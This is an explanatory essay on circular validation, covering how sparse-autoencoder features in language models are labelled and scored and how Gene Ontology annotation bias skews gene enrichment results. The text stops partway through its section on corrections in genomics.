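# Circular validation of interpretability features: when looking meaningful counts as evidence

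## What is being validated when a feature looks meaningful?

Interpretability research tries to work out what goes on inside a neural network. Much of this work now breaks a network's internal activity into thousands of parts, called features, and gives each one a short description, such as "Arabic script" or "plural nouns". Often the evidence that a description is right is that it makes sense to a person or a second language model that compares it with the feature.

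Researchers validate a result circularly when they accept it because it passed a test that uses the same data, selection rule or prior knowledge as the procedure that produced it. A feature that passes such a test may be real, but passing gives little reason to believe that it is.

### Features and sparse autoencoders

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token, every layer of the network produces a long list of numbers, called its activations. Looking for meaning in the individual numbers, the neurons, mostly fails. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A common hypothesis is that networks represent more things than they have neurons, and that each thing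 corresponds to a direction, which is a particular weighting of many neurons.

A feature is such a direction, together with a rule for how active it is on a given token. Bricken and colleagues write the activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ as a sum of features:

$$\mathbf{x} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Here $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is its activity (zero or a positive number), and $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant offset. To find the directions they train a sparse autoencoder, a small network with two halves. The encoder computes the activities:

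$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_d)+\mathbf{b}_e\big)_i$$

ReLU is a function that replaces negative numbers with zero; $W_e$, $\mathbf{b}_d$ and $\mathbf{b}_e$ are weights and offsets that training adjusts. The decoder then uses the sum above to rebuild an approximation $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$. Training tries to make this quantity small, on average, over a great many activation vectors:

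$$\lVert \mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i(\mathbf{x})|$$

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The right-hand term is the sparsity penalty, which grows with feature activity, so minimizing the total leaves most features at zero on most tokens. The constant $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between accuracy and sparsity. Without the penalty, the problem would have no useful answer, because there are infinitely many ways to write $\mathbf{x}$ as a sum when there are more directions than neurons.

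The researcher chooses how many features the autoencoder learns, and the full set is called its dictionary. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, puts the usual range today at 100,000 to 10 million features per model.

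The training objective has no term for meaning or for what the network does with $\mathbf{x}$ in later layers. So researchers have to establish separately whether the features look meaningful and whether they affect the network's output.

### How a feature gets its label

Reading a hundred thousand features by hand is impractical, so the standard method is to have a language model describe them. This method dates from May 2023, when *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues) used GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 and then score its own descriptions. The vast majority of the descriptions scored poorly, though over 1,000 neurons got one that scored at least 0.8. Other groups soon applied the same method to the features of sparse autoencoders.

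Suppose that feature 4127 in a dictionary of 50,000 features is active wherever a text sets an upper limit on a quantity, with phrases like "no more than" or "up to", and that nobody knows this. The feature happens to be most active in the leaflets that come with medicines.

Researchers first collect examples by running the network over a large body of text and recording where each feature is active. Bills and colleagues ran 50,000 examples and kept the twenty with the strongest activity (according to Atkinson and Feucht, *Automated Interpretability*, 2024). Paulo, Mallen and colleagues used ten million tokens of web text and showed the labeller 32-token excerpts (*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, 2024). For feature 4127, the twenty strongest examples all come from medicine leaflets.

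A language model, the labeller, then receives these excerpts with the active tokens marked, usually with the strength of the activity, and writes a short description of what they have in common, called the label. For feature 4127, the label is "medical dosage instructions". Finally, another language model, the scorer, gets the label and some further text, and predicts where the feature is active. The auto-interpretability score measures how well these predictions match the feature's actual activity.

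There are several ways to set the scorer's task. In simulation, the original one, the scorer predicts a level of activity for every token. The score is the Pearson correlation between the true activities $a_t$ and the predictions $\hat{a}_t$:

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t-\bar{a})(\hat{a}_t-\bar{\hat{a}})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t-\bar{a})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (\hat{a}_t-\bar{\hat{a}})^2}}$$

A value of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly with the truth, and guessing gives a value of 0. Doubling every prediction doesn't change the value, because it depends only on the pattern of rises and falls.

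Simulation is slow and expensive. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, estimated in 2024 that labelling and scoring 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost about 200,000 dollars with earlier methods and 1,300 dollars with its own, which include two scoring methods called detection and fuzzing. In detection, the scorer reads whole excerpts and says which of them activate the feature. In fuzzing, some tokens in each excerpt are marked, and the scorer says whether the marks are in the right place. An excerpt about feature 4127 might correctly mark "no more than" or wrongly mark "with water" later in the same sentence. A label that gets the topic right can do well at detection and still fail at fuzzing. Both methods agree only partly with simulation. Across 600 scores, Paulo and colleagues found a rank correlation with simulation of 0.70 for fuzzing and 0.44 for detection.

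Detection and fuzzing treat the label as a classifier, and a classifier can go wrong in two directions. EleutherAI's example is a feature that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word stop" is too broad, and "stop after don't" is too narrow. Balanced accuracy counts both kinds of error equally:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\text{share of active items called active} + \text{share of silent items called silent}\big)$$

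EleutherAI's fuzzing test had 50 correctly marked examples for every 20 incorrectly marked ones. A scorer that ignores the label and always answers "correct" is right 71 per cent of the time, but its balanced accuracy is $\tfrac{1}{2}(1+0) = 0.5$, the same as flipping a coin gives on average. Some papers instead report the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which suits a scorer that gives a degree of confidence. It is the probability that a randomly chosen active item gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen silent one, so 0.5 is again chance and 1 is perfect.

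A score of 0.84 should be judged against a baseline of 0.5 only if the test items cannot be classified without the label. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined stored fuzzing runs for 500 GPT-2 features on Neuronpedia, a public website of features and labels. The wrongly marked excerpts had 3.6 marks on average, and the correctly marked ones had 1.9. A rule that used only the number of marks, and was given the number in the wrong excerpts, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969 without the labels. Language models that read the labels reached 0.838. Chen does not show that the models used the mark count, or that published rankings of features are wrong, but the level of a score on such data is weak evidence about the label.

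The scores are also noisy. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, repeated the whole procedure on two models, varying the texts, the random draw of examples, the labeller and the wording of the same label. Together, these choices changed the scores more than the autoencoder's design did. When features were scored by simulation or detection, the ten best-scoring features on one random draw overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as expected by chance.

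### What a good label can support

Suppose feature 4127's label gets a high score anyway. People tend to draw one of three conclusions, and they need quite different evidence.

The score measures only how well the label predicts when the feature is active, and a label can predict this well without distinguishing the feature from others. McCann examined 722 features that human experts had labelled in two language models and found only 235 distinct labels. The label "plural nouns" covered 101 features across 18 layers, so a perfect score for that label would not show which of the 101 features it described.

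A stronger conclusion is that the network learned the feature, meaning that training put something into the network that corresponds to this direction. But text has structure of its own. Medicine leaflets use different words from football reports, and much of that difference will survive almost any processing, so an autoencoder could find a "medical" direction that doesn't depend on what the network learned. Bricken and colleagues raised this possibility about their own features. It remains a concern because dictionaries trained on networks with random weights can score close to those trained on networks that have been trained.

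The strongest conclusion is that the network uses the feature in its computation, so that changing the feature's activity would change the output in the way the label suggests. This doesn't follow from the score, as an example in OpenAI's announcement of the 2023 work shows. A neuron that is active on full stops might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might advance a count of sentences. The label "full stops" predicts its activity equally well in both cases.

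To test whether a model uses a feature, a researcher has to intervene, for instance by setting the feature's activity to zero and watching the output. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, ran such tests on GPT-4's labels and reported that even the most confident ones had high error rates and little to no causal effect. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, give an example from a larger model, Gemma-2-9B. Asked to continue "In Turkey, people commonly speak", the model gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. The researchers ranked features by how strongly their activity was associated with the model's answers on tasks like this. Switching off the top-ranked feature barely changed the probability, while switching off the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. They chose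 this example after seeing the results, so it shows that this can happen, not how often it does.

They argue that no amount of evidence about when a feature is active can, in general, establish what changing it will do. Running a network on ordinary text shows only how it responds to the activity that such text produces. An intervention can produce activity that ordinary text never does, and two networks that agree on all ordinary text may respond differently to it.

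A feature can also have an effect on the output that is easy to describe even when the text that activates it is not. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes the model produce words related to reputation, but there is no simple description of the text that activates it. It would count as uninterpretable under a score based on activity.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) uses Jacovi and Goldberg's distinction between plausibility, which is how convincing an interpretation is to people, and faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning. Someone who says a feature looks meaningful is judging plausibility.

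### Double dipping and the three forms of circularity

Neuroscientists argued about circular tests well before anyone labelled features. In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009) used the term "double dipping" for using the same data set both to select what to analyse and to analyse it. They took brain scans of people looking at pictures and kept the voxels (small cubes of brain tissue) that responded differently under different conditions. Then they split the scans into a training half and a test half and tried to decode what kind of object a person was seeing and which of two tasks they were doing. Accuracy was above 90 per cent for both, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

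They then ran the same analysis on random numbers and got equivalent results. The split into halves was itself sound, but they had already chosen the voxels using all the data. When they selected voxels from independent data instead, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real scans, accuracy at decoding the task also fell to chance, while accuracy at decoding the object category dropped to about 75 per cent and remained statistically significant. So one of the two findings was spurious and the other was real but exaggerated, and the circular analysis gave no way to distinguish them.

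Kriegeskorte and colleagues also checked all 134 brain-imaging papers of this type that five leading journals published in 2008, and found that at least 57 (42 per cent) contained an analysis that was circular in this sense. They added that this did not make the papers' main claims wrong. The term "double dipping" has since spread to other fields. In genomics, for example, it refers to sorting cells into groups by their gene activity and then using the same data to test which genes differ between the groups. The *ClusterDE* method corrects for this.

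The most obvious form of circularity is using the same examples to name a feature and to test the name. Suppose a labeller reads twenty leaflets and names feature 4127 "medical dosage instructions". If the scorer tests that label on the same leaflets, it will score well whatever the feature does elsewhere. Researchers know this, and current practice avoids this form of circularity. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) describes how the scorer in SAEBench, a public set of tests for sparse autoencoders, works on held-out examples. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) likewise tested labels on a new sample of tokens, some where the feature was active and some where it was silent.

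Fresh examples can still come from the same narrow range of activity, though. The next twenty strongest examples for feature 4127 are also medicine leaflets. Paulo and colleagues warn that using the strongest examples both to write and to score labels biases which labels people find and which ones score well. For the Arabic-script feature that Bricken and colleagues studied, 98 per cent of the tokens were in Arabic script where its activity was highest, but only 25 per cent were where it was barely active. Feature 4127's weaker activity falls on speed limits and loan ceilings, where its label is wrong. Drawing test examples from every level of activity, as Paulo and colleagues did, would expose this error.

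In shared selection, researchers keep features because they look sensible and then report, as a finding, that the features look sensible. Bricken and colleagues say they wanted a metric for whether an autoencoder was working, found none that satisfied them, and relied on several guides instead, the first being "Do the features seem interpretable?" This is a reasonable way to tune a method, but it means the interpretability of the final dictionary is partly a result of their selection.

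Suppose a team trains six dictionaries, keeps the one whose features are easiest to interpret, and fills a gallery with the features that have the clearest labels. Feature 4127 is included because "medical dosage instructions" is a clear label, while a neighbouring feature with a muddled label is left out. A visitor to the gallery concludes that the network represents text in tidy human concepts. Testing the features on new text would not correct that impression, just as a clean split of the brain scans did not rescue the decoding. It would help to test the features on something that played no part in the selection. Bricken and colleagues could do this because their autoencoder was trained without information about how features affect the model's output. When they switched off the Arabic-script feature, the model got worse at predicting Arabic script.

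Shared prior knowledge is harder to detect, because it can affect the result even when the data are new and fairly selected. The labeller proposes a concept it already knows, and the judge, whether a person or a language model, approves the label because it knows the same concept. Suppose the team now tests feature 4127 on new text from every level of activity, and the score drops from 0.95 to 0.75, which is still well above 0.5. A reader finds a parking notice and a mortgage offer among the misses and dismisses them as noise, because medical dosage is a familiar topic and the label fits most of the examples. The reader doesn't think of "upper limits on quantities" as a rival label, because people don't sort texts that way. The labeller and the reader agree partly because they share the same concepts, so their agreement is weaker evidence for the label than agreement between independent judges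 would be.

Neuroscience has a precedent for this as well. Rubinov (2023), in *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience*, separates circular analysis of noise, which is the double-dipping problem, from circular analysis of knowledge, in which a researcher tests a new idea against a null model that leaves out well-known facts, and then mistakes a restatement of those facts for a discovery. Rubinov estimates that this has affected more than three thousand studies in a decade. The match with feature labels is loose, since Rubinov is concerned with redundant explanations, while a label like feature 4127's is mistaken. But in both cases researchers mistake what they already know for something they found in the data, and collecting more data of the same sort does not help.

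A feature that corresponds to no familiar concept is at an even greater disadvantage. OpenAI's announcement acknowledges that some neurons may represent things that people have no words for. Such a feature would get a vague label and a low score, and would probably be dismissed as uninterpretable. It is hard to measure how often this happens when the prior knowledge is in a reader's head or a language model's weights. In genomics, that knowledge is in public databases, so anyone can count how much is recorded about each gene.

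## Why do gene enrichment results favour well-studied genes?

Most of this recorded knowledge is in the Gene Ontology, a public database with two parts. One is a vocabulary of terms for what genes do, arranged in a hierarchy from the general ("cell cycle") to the specific ("response to interferon-gamma"). The other is a list of annotations, each of which links a gene to a term, roughly as a label describes a feature. A gene with a specific term also counts as a member of every broader term above it. As Tomczak, Mortensen and colleagues (2018) report in *Interpretation of biological experiments changes with evolution of the Gene Ontology*, the vocabulary had 40,810 terms by January 2015. Software had assigned 57 per cent of the annotations of human genes without a curator checking them, and curators had assigned the rest.

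### The enrichment test

An experiment that measures thousands of genes at once usually produces a list of genes, such as the hundred whose activity differs most between diseased and healthy tissue. Researchers then use an enrichment test to check whether the list contains more genes annotated with a given term than expected by chance.

Suppose that $N$ genes could have ended up on the list and that $K$ of them belong to the term. The list has $n$ genes, of which $k$ belong to the term. If chance alone had picked the list, the probability of at least $k$ hits would be

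$$p = \sum_{i=k}^{\min(n,K)} \frac{\binom{K}{i}\binom{N-K}{n-i}}{\binom{N}{n}}$$

The denominator counts all possible lists of $n$ genes, and the numerator counts those with exactly $i$ members of the term. This is called the hypergeometric test.

If 200 of 20,000 genes are annotated with a term, a random list of 100 genes would contain $100 \times 200 / 20{,}000 = 1$ of them on average. If a list contains 5, $p$ is roughly 0.003. Researchers test thousands of terms at once and would adjust this figure before calling the term enriched, but five times the expected number looks like a finding.

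Now suppose that the list could only have come from 5,000 well-annotated genes, and that 190 of the term's 200 members are among them. The expected number of hits is now $100 \times 190 / 5{,}000 = 3.8$, and about a third of random lists would have 5 or more, so the same five hits no longer support the apparent finding. Adjusting for the number of terms would not have fixed the mistake, because the error is in $N$ and $K$. This error is easy to make because, according to *Functional Enrichment Analysis of Regulatory Elements*, the reference list is usually the entire genome.

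Uneven annotation causes this error only when gene lists lean towards well-annotated genes. If every gene had the same chance of being on the list, $p$ would be correct for each term however unevenly the annotations were spread. There is some evidence that lists do lean this way. Maertens, Tran and colleagues (2020), in *Functionally Enigmatic Genes in Cancer*, classed genes with no more than about 50 publications as poorly studied. When they kept only the 10,000 genes whose activity varied most across tumours, the share of poorly studied genes fell from 78 per cent to about 70. Pritykin, Ghersi and Singh (2015), in *Genome-Wide Detection and Analysis of Multifunctional Genes*, found that human and fly genes with several recorded functions are active in more tissues than other annotated genes, so a study of any one tissue is probably more likely to pick them up. Both tendencies are far weaker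 than the complete exclusion in the example, so the distortion in a real study should usually be smaller.

A gene annotated with a thousand terms also adds a hit to a thousand tests, so a handful of such genes can raise the scores of many terms together. Whatever unannotated genes were doing in the experiment is missing from the summary, because they add nothing to any test. *GeneWalk identifies relevant gene functions for a biological context* describes a related bias: Fisher's exact test, whose one-sided form is the calculation above, overestimates the significance of terms with many members.

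### How unevenly the annotations are spread

Ryan, Sahay and colleagues (2025), in *Pathway Analysis Interpretation in the Multi-Omic Era*, counted the terms attached to each human gene in a release from October 2024. The median gene had about 72. TGFB1, the gene for a well-known growth factor, had 1,010, while C6orf62 had 2. Another 611 protein-coding genes had none.

Those counts include automatic annotations. Tomczak and colleagues excluded these, along with terms that only give a location in the cell, and found that a third of protein-coding genes had no annotations in 2015. The 16 per cent of genes with more than ten annotations accounted for 58 per cent of all annotations. The skew remained when automatic annotations were included, with 27 per cent of genes accounting for 69 per cent of annotations.

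To follow the trend over time, Haynes, Tomczak and Khatri (2018), in *Gene annotation bias impedes biomedical research*, used the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of income. For $m$ genes, where gene $i$ has $x_i$ annotations, it is

$$G = \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j} |x_i - x_j|}{2m\sum_i x_i}$$

The value is 0 if every gene has the same number of annotations and approaches 1 if a single gene has them all. It rose from 0.25 in 2001 to 0.47 in 2017, and seven other measures of inequality rose too. The same researchers found even higher values in other databases, such as 0.68 for protein structures and 0.70 for links between drugs and genes.

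The calculation that shows this rise covers only genes with at least one annotation, and the number of those grew from 9,664 to 17,314. If the other genes on the researchers' list of 20,698 human protein-coding genes are counted as zeros, the coefficient falls from about 0.65 in 2001 to about 0.56 in 2017. The database came to cover many more genes, but annotations became less evenly distributed among the genes it covered.

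Haynes and colleagues found little sign that the uneven spread arises because researchers study the genes that matter most. They used their own collection of gene-activity data, which covered 104 diseases and other conditions and more than 41,000 patients. For each pair of a disease and a gene with at least ten publications, they compared the number of publications with the strength of the evidence that the gene's activity changes in the disease. The rank correlation was −0.003. Only 19.5 per cent of the published pairs showed a change in activity at a false discovery rate of 5 per cent. The correlation with evidence from genetic variants was also close to zero, at 0.017. The number of publications correlated weakly with the gene's number of annotations, at 0.11.

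The published links may still be correct despite these figures. The researchers point out that a gene can matter in a disease without changing its activity, as BRCA1 does in breast cancer. Leaving out pairs with fewer than ten publications may also have weakened the correlation. But Maertens and colleagues reached a similar result with different measures. In data on prostate cancer, colon cancer and glioma (a brain tumour), the number of publications on a gene had no consistent relation to its links with other genes or to how strongly it tracked disease severity.

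They also found that the gaps are systematic. Poorly studied genes are more likely to exist only in primates and less likely to cause a disease with a simple pattern of inheritance. When the researchers grouped the prostate-cancer genes by similar activity, about 81 per cent of the genes in one group concerned with RNA processing were poorly studied, compared with 34 per cent in the group concerned with cell division. A summary of a gene list from this cancer based on its enriched terms is therefore likely to include more about cell division than about RNA processing, for reasons that have little to do with the tumour.

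### From annotation to hypothesis and back

Haynes and colleagues think the usual way of doing experiments keeps the inequality going. A team measures all genes, gets a list of several hundred, and runs an enrichment test on it. The team then forms a hypothesis about one of the significant terms and tests it on genes from the list that carry that term, which by definition are already annotated. It publishes what it learns about those genes, and curators add the findings to the database. The unannotated genes on the list stay obscure, and the next team starts with a slightly more lopsided database.

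To test this account against the history of the database, they simulated its growth from the first release under different rules. In one simulation, every gene was equally likely to receive a new annotation. In another, the chance was proportional to the gene's initial share of annotations, and in others it rose faster than that share. The real history looked most like the simulations in which genes that started with more annotations extended their lead. This is consistent with the feedback loop, but also with some genes being easier to study or having more functions to discover.

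Two examples show what the loop can leave out. Tomczak and colleagues mention a set of 11 genes whose activity reveals sepsis two to five days before doctors diagnose it. Seven of the 11 had fewer than ten publications each, while the cancer gene TP53 had more than 7,700. Haynes and colleagues cite their own work on PTK7, a gene of unknown function that they linked to lung cancer from activity data alone. It later became the target of an experimental drug. Both examples come from people with a stake in the method that found them, and they don't show how many obscure genes would yield nothing useful if studied.

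Early discoveries can also determine how later researchers understand a term. Ryan and colleagues give the example of tumour necrosis factor (TNF), which got its name because early researchers saw it kill tumours. It turned out to have roles in inflammation, immunity and signalling between brain cells, but the "TNF pathway" kept its name. Feature 4127 in the previous section was similarly named "medical dosage instructions" after the setting where it was easiest to see.

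### One ranking for every function

A striking demonstration of the bias comes from a related task, predicting gene function. Biologists often predict what an unstudied gene does from the genes it is connected to, an approach known as guilt by association. The connections may be physical contacts between proteins or coexpression (two genes tending to be active at the same time). An algorithm receives the network and some known members of a term, then ranks all other genes by how likely they are to belong to the term. Researchers score the algorithm by hiding some known members and checking how high it ranks them.

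Gillis and Pavlidis (2011), in *The Impact of Multifunctional Genes on "Guilt by Association" Analysis*, asked how well one could do at this without any network. They gave each gene a multifunctionality score, which *Gene Function Prediction from Functional Association Networks Using Kernel Partial Least Squares* writes out in a form close to this:

$$s_a = \sum_{i\,:\,a \in T_i} \frac{1}{|T_i|\,(N-|T_i|)}$$

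The sum runs over the terms $T_i$ that gene $a$ belongs to, where $|T_i|$ is the number of genes in the term and $N$ is the total number of genes. The score is a count of the gene's terms, weighted towards smaller terms. With 20,000 genes in total, belonging to a term with 20 genes adds about 48 times as much to the score as belonging to a term with 1,000.

They then sorted the genes by this score and used the same list as the prediction for every term, so the top candidate was the same gene for every function. The mean AUROC was 0.90. Chance is 0.5, and researchers in this field consider anything above 0.7 good.

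The reason is easiest to see with two genes, one that belongs to 100 terms and one that belongs to a single term. Anyone who has to put them in a fixed order for all terms will be right far more often by putting the first gene on top. The exact weights follow from the definition of the AUROC. Let $r_a$ be the rank of gene $a$, with $N$ for the top gene and 1 for the bottom one. In terms of these ranks, the AUROC for term $T_i$ is

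$$\mathrm{AUROC}_i = \frac{\sum_{a \in T_i} r_a - \tfrac{1}{2}|T_i|(|T_i|+1)}{|T_i|\,(N-|T_i|)}$$

Averaging over $M$ terms and collecting everything that multiplies each gene's rank gives

$$\text{mean AUROC} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_a r_a\, s_a - \text{constant}$$

This is largest when genes are sorted from highest to lowest $s_a$, so no single ranking can do better than sorting by multifunctionality.

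This ranking is worthless as a prediction because it comes from the same annotations it then "predicts", and Gillis and Pavlidis themselves call it circular. The result still matters because an algorithm could reach a high score in the same way, without anyone noticing, by relying on some property of the data that correlates with multifunctionality.

They found one in node degree, the number of connections a gene has in the network. In a coexpression network, its rank correlation with the number of terms was only 0.28, but that was enough. Ranking genes by degree, again with one list for all terms, ignores which genes are connected to each other. The table compares this ranking with GeneMANIA, an algorithm built for the task, and a support vector machine (SVM), a general-purpose classifier. KEGG is another database of gene functions.

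| Network | Functions from | Algorithm | Algorithm's score | Score of node degree alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein interactions | Gene Ontology | GeneMANIA | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Protein interactions | Gene Ontology | SVM | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Protein interactions | KEGG | GeneMANIA | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| Protein interactions | KEGG | SVM | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Coexpression | Gene Ontology | GeneMANIA | 0.59 | 0.54 |
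| Coexpression | Gene Ontology | SVM | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| Coexpression | KEGG | GeneMANIA | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Coexpression, strongest links only | Gene Ontology | GeneMANIA | 0.55 | 0.52 |

The scores are AUROCs for GeneMANIA and rates of correct classification for the SVM. In the first row, GeneMANIA scores 0.20 above chance, and node degree alone accounts for 0.13 of that. Node degree equals or beats the SVM in all three comparisons, but these are weaker evidence because the SVM had to work on small batches of genes and so had less information. GeneMANIA and node degree also do well on the same terms, with a correlation of 0.95 between their scores across terms in the first row.

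Gillis and Pavlidis also built networks in which the link between two genes depended only on the product of their degrees, so the links contained no information about specific partners. On protein interactions and KEGG functions, GeneMANIA did only slightly better with the real network than with the artificial one. In yeast, they also measured the similarity of linked genes' annotations directly, without running the algorithms. The average similarity was 0.41 in the combined real networks, 0.37 in the artificial ones and 0.23 for random links.

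However, the networks do contain some real information about specific partners. For two terms, Gillis and Pavlidis compared the real network with 1,000 random ones in which every gene kept its own degree. One term had an AUROC of 0.67, and none of the random networks came close ($p < 0.001$). The other had a higher AUROC, 0.78, but weaker evidence that specific partners mattered ($p \approx 0.035$), because its members had so many connections that random networks did nearly as well.

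The ranking also works outside the database it came from. Gillis and Pavlidis used it to predict which genes geneticists had linked to particular diseases, and it did slightly better than GeneMANIA with a protein network. For example, it scored 0.78 against 0.74 for Alzheimer's disease and 0.71 against 0.67 for autism. Across 4,069 sets of disease genes from another catalogue, it averaged 0.76. The ranking is the same for every disease, so it contains nothing specific to any of them. It might do well because famous genes get more follow-up in disease studies, because disease genes become famous, or because genes with many functions cause more diseases when they fail.

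All of this concerns prediction, and there is less evidence that enrichment tests are biased in the same way. Gillis and Pavlidis mention a preliminary analysis, which they do not show, that found multifunctional genes were more likely to appear in lists of genes with changed activity. They expected enrichment results to suffer from the same bias.

### New annotations for old data

If enrichment results depend on what curators have recorded, they should change when the records change, even if nobody repeats the experiment. Alam-Faruque, Hill and colleagues (2014) describe such a change to the records in *Representing Kidney Development Using the Gene Ontology*. The Gene Ontology had only 21 terms for the development of the kidney and similar organs. Working with kidney specialists, they added 522 more and made about 9,600 kidney-related annotations. The mouse protein PAX8, which previously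 had one kidney term, gained 32 annotations.

They then returned to a 2004 study that listed genes with raised or lowered activity in the filtering units of kidneys damaged by diabetes. They ran two enrichment programs on these lists, first with the March 2009 version of the database, from before the project, and then with the March 2012 version. For the genes with raised activity, the number of enriched terms rose from 42 to 182 in one program and from 22 to 139 in the other. For the genes with lowered activity, it rose from 48 to 127 and from 21 to 85. Most of the 2012 terms had not been enriched in 2009. In one of the 2012 analyses, the top term was "glomerulus development" (a glomerulus is one of the filtering units), which had not appeared before.

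The size of the change is not typical, because the curators had deliberately annotated the proteins on these lists. The vocabulary and the reference list also changed between the two versions, and the study did not compare the results with a list that the curators had left alone. It still shows that the summary of the same measurements can be very different after three years of curation.

Alam-Faruque and colleagues regard the new results as better because they are more specific and agree with what is known about the disease. They are indeed more specific, since the 2004 study had reported vague terms such as "homeostatic process". But the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the curators' annotations and the expectations about the disease both come from the published literature and were therefore likely to agree. The previous section described the same kind of shared prior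 knowledge, but here there is a record of when it entered the test.

The results can also change without a special project. Tomczak and colleagues tested a list of 967 genes that respond to influenza against yearly versions of the database. Biologists have known since 1981 that the body produces interferon-gamma in response to the virus, so the term "response to interferon-gamma" ought to be enriched. The term was not added to the vocabulary until 2008, and until 2011 it had 15 human genes, two of which were on the list. By 2012 it had 87 genes and was significant. The swine flu pandemic happened in 2009, and the number of influenza papers published per year roughly doubled. The researchers think this surge of interest probably led to the extra annotations. The list had four enriched terms with the 2004 database, none related to immunity, and 112 with the 2015 database.

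Earlier studies had found enrichment results fairly stable over time. Tomczak and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the longer period they covered and partly to their measure of overlap, which counts two terms as completely different even when they mean nearly the same thing. Their figures therefore overstate how much a biologist's reading of the results would change. This hardly affects the influenza case, where results from the older database showed no sign of an immune response.

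### Do some genes simply do more?

Even a perfect database would have uneven records, because some genes have more functions than others. It would give more terms to a gene that helps control growth in every tissue than to one that makes a single enzyme in the liver.

Pritykin and colleagues provide the best evidence for this. Two terms may describe the same activity in different words, so they counted a gene as multifunctional only if it had two terms of similar specificity from separate parts of the hierarchy, and if those terms did not share more genes than expected by chance. Of 9,664 annotated human genes, 2,517 met these criteria. These genes differed from the others in ways that do not depend on how much they have been studied. They had changed less during evolution, and their proteins had more interaction partners even in large-scale experiments that did not focus on genes researchers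 already favoured. About 53 per cent were essential for survival, judging by the matching genes in mice, compared with 42 per cent of the others.

Multifunctional genes were also more often involved in inherited disease (32 per cent against 21 per cent). These genes were better studied too, so the researchers compared genes with the same number of publications, and the difference remained. This is hard to explain if genes appear multifunctional only because they have been studied more.

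Still, genes were classed as multifunctional based only on their annotations, so an unstudied gene with five functions would be in the comparison group or missing from the analysis. Pritykin and colleagues accept that new experiments would move genes from one group to the other, and that nearly all genes may prove multifunctional to some degree. Essential and widely active genes are also easier to notice, which would draw researchers to them and produce some of the same correlations. The data support a partly biological explanation for the inequality, but they don't show how large the biological part is, or whether the difference between TGFB1's 1,010 terms and C6orf62's 2 reflects what the genes do.

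Gillis and Pavlidis stress that their results hold whether multifunctionality is a true property of genes or an artefact of how people study them. TNF, for example, has one of the highest scores on their measure of multifunctionality. Even if all its annotations are correct, finding it on a gene list gives little indication of which of its many functions was at work in the experiment. Because such genes may play a part in so many functions, Gillis and Pavlidis recommend discounting them when the question is about one in particular.

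## Which corrections did genomics adopt, and how well do they work?

Discounting multifunctional genes addresses only one of the errors in an enrichment test. The test can also be wrong if it compares the list with genes that could never have been on it, or if it counts genes whose expression rises and falls together as independent evidence. Genomics has developed a correction for each of these errors, but most of the corrections don't address the others.

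### The background list

Researchers often use the whole genome as the background list, the $N$ genes in the hypergeometric test. Timmons, Szkop and Gallagher (2015), in *Multiple sources of bias confound functional enrichment analysis of global -omics data*, give three reasons why this is usually wrong. First, every measuring technology covers some kinds of gene better than others. On one common gene chip, genes linked to "acetylation" are overrepresented compared with the genome ($p < 7 \times 10^{-51}$) before any sample is measured. Second, some genes are so hard to detect that they never appear to change. Third, each tissue expresses a different set of genes, so a list from muscle will lean towards muscle genes whatever the experiment tested.

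Timmons and colleagues give the example of a study of people's muscles before and after bed rest. The team ran about 40,000 statistical tests without correcting for their number, then compared the resulting gene list with a standard database. The enriched terms concerned metabolism and proteins, which are known to change in disused muscle, and the team took this as evidence that the list was accurate. Timmons and colleagues object that gene lists from muscle tend to be enriched for these terms anyway. The validation was circular because the choice of tissue influenced both the list and the terms, and the team then used the plausible result to defend the statistics that produced it. According to Timmons and colleagues, clinical studies very often use enrichment in this way to make up for small samples and loose thresholds.

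One recommended correction limits the background list to genes that the experiment could measure reliably and that were active in the tissue. It keeps the same formula and involves no shuffling. Both sides of the comparison now share the same technology and tissue, so these can no longer produce an enriched term by themselves. In studies by the researchers who recommend it, this correction tended to weaken the enriched terms or remove them completely. It is imperfect because no technology detects all active genes equally well. In fat cells, for instance, one type of chip detected about twice as many genes as were found in published sequencing data. The correction also does little about annotation bias, because heavily annotated genes that are active and easy to measure stay on the background list.

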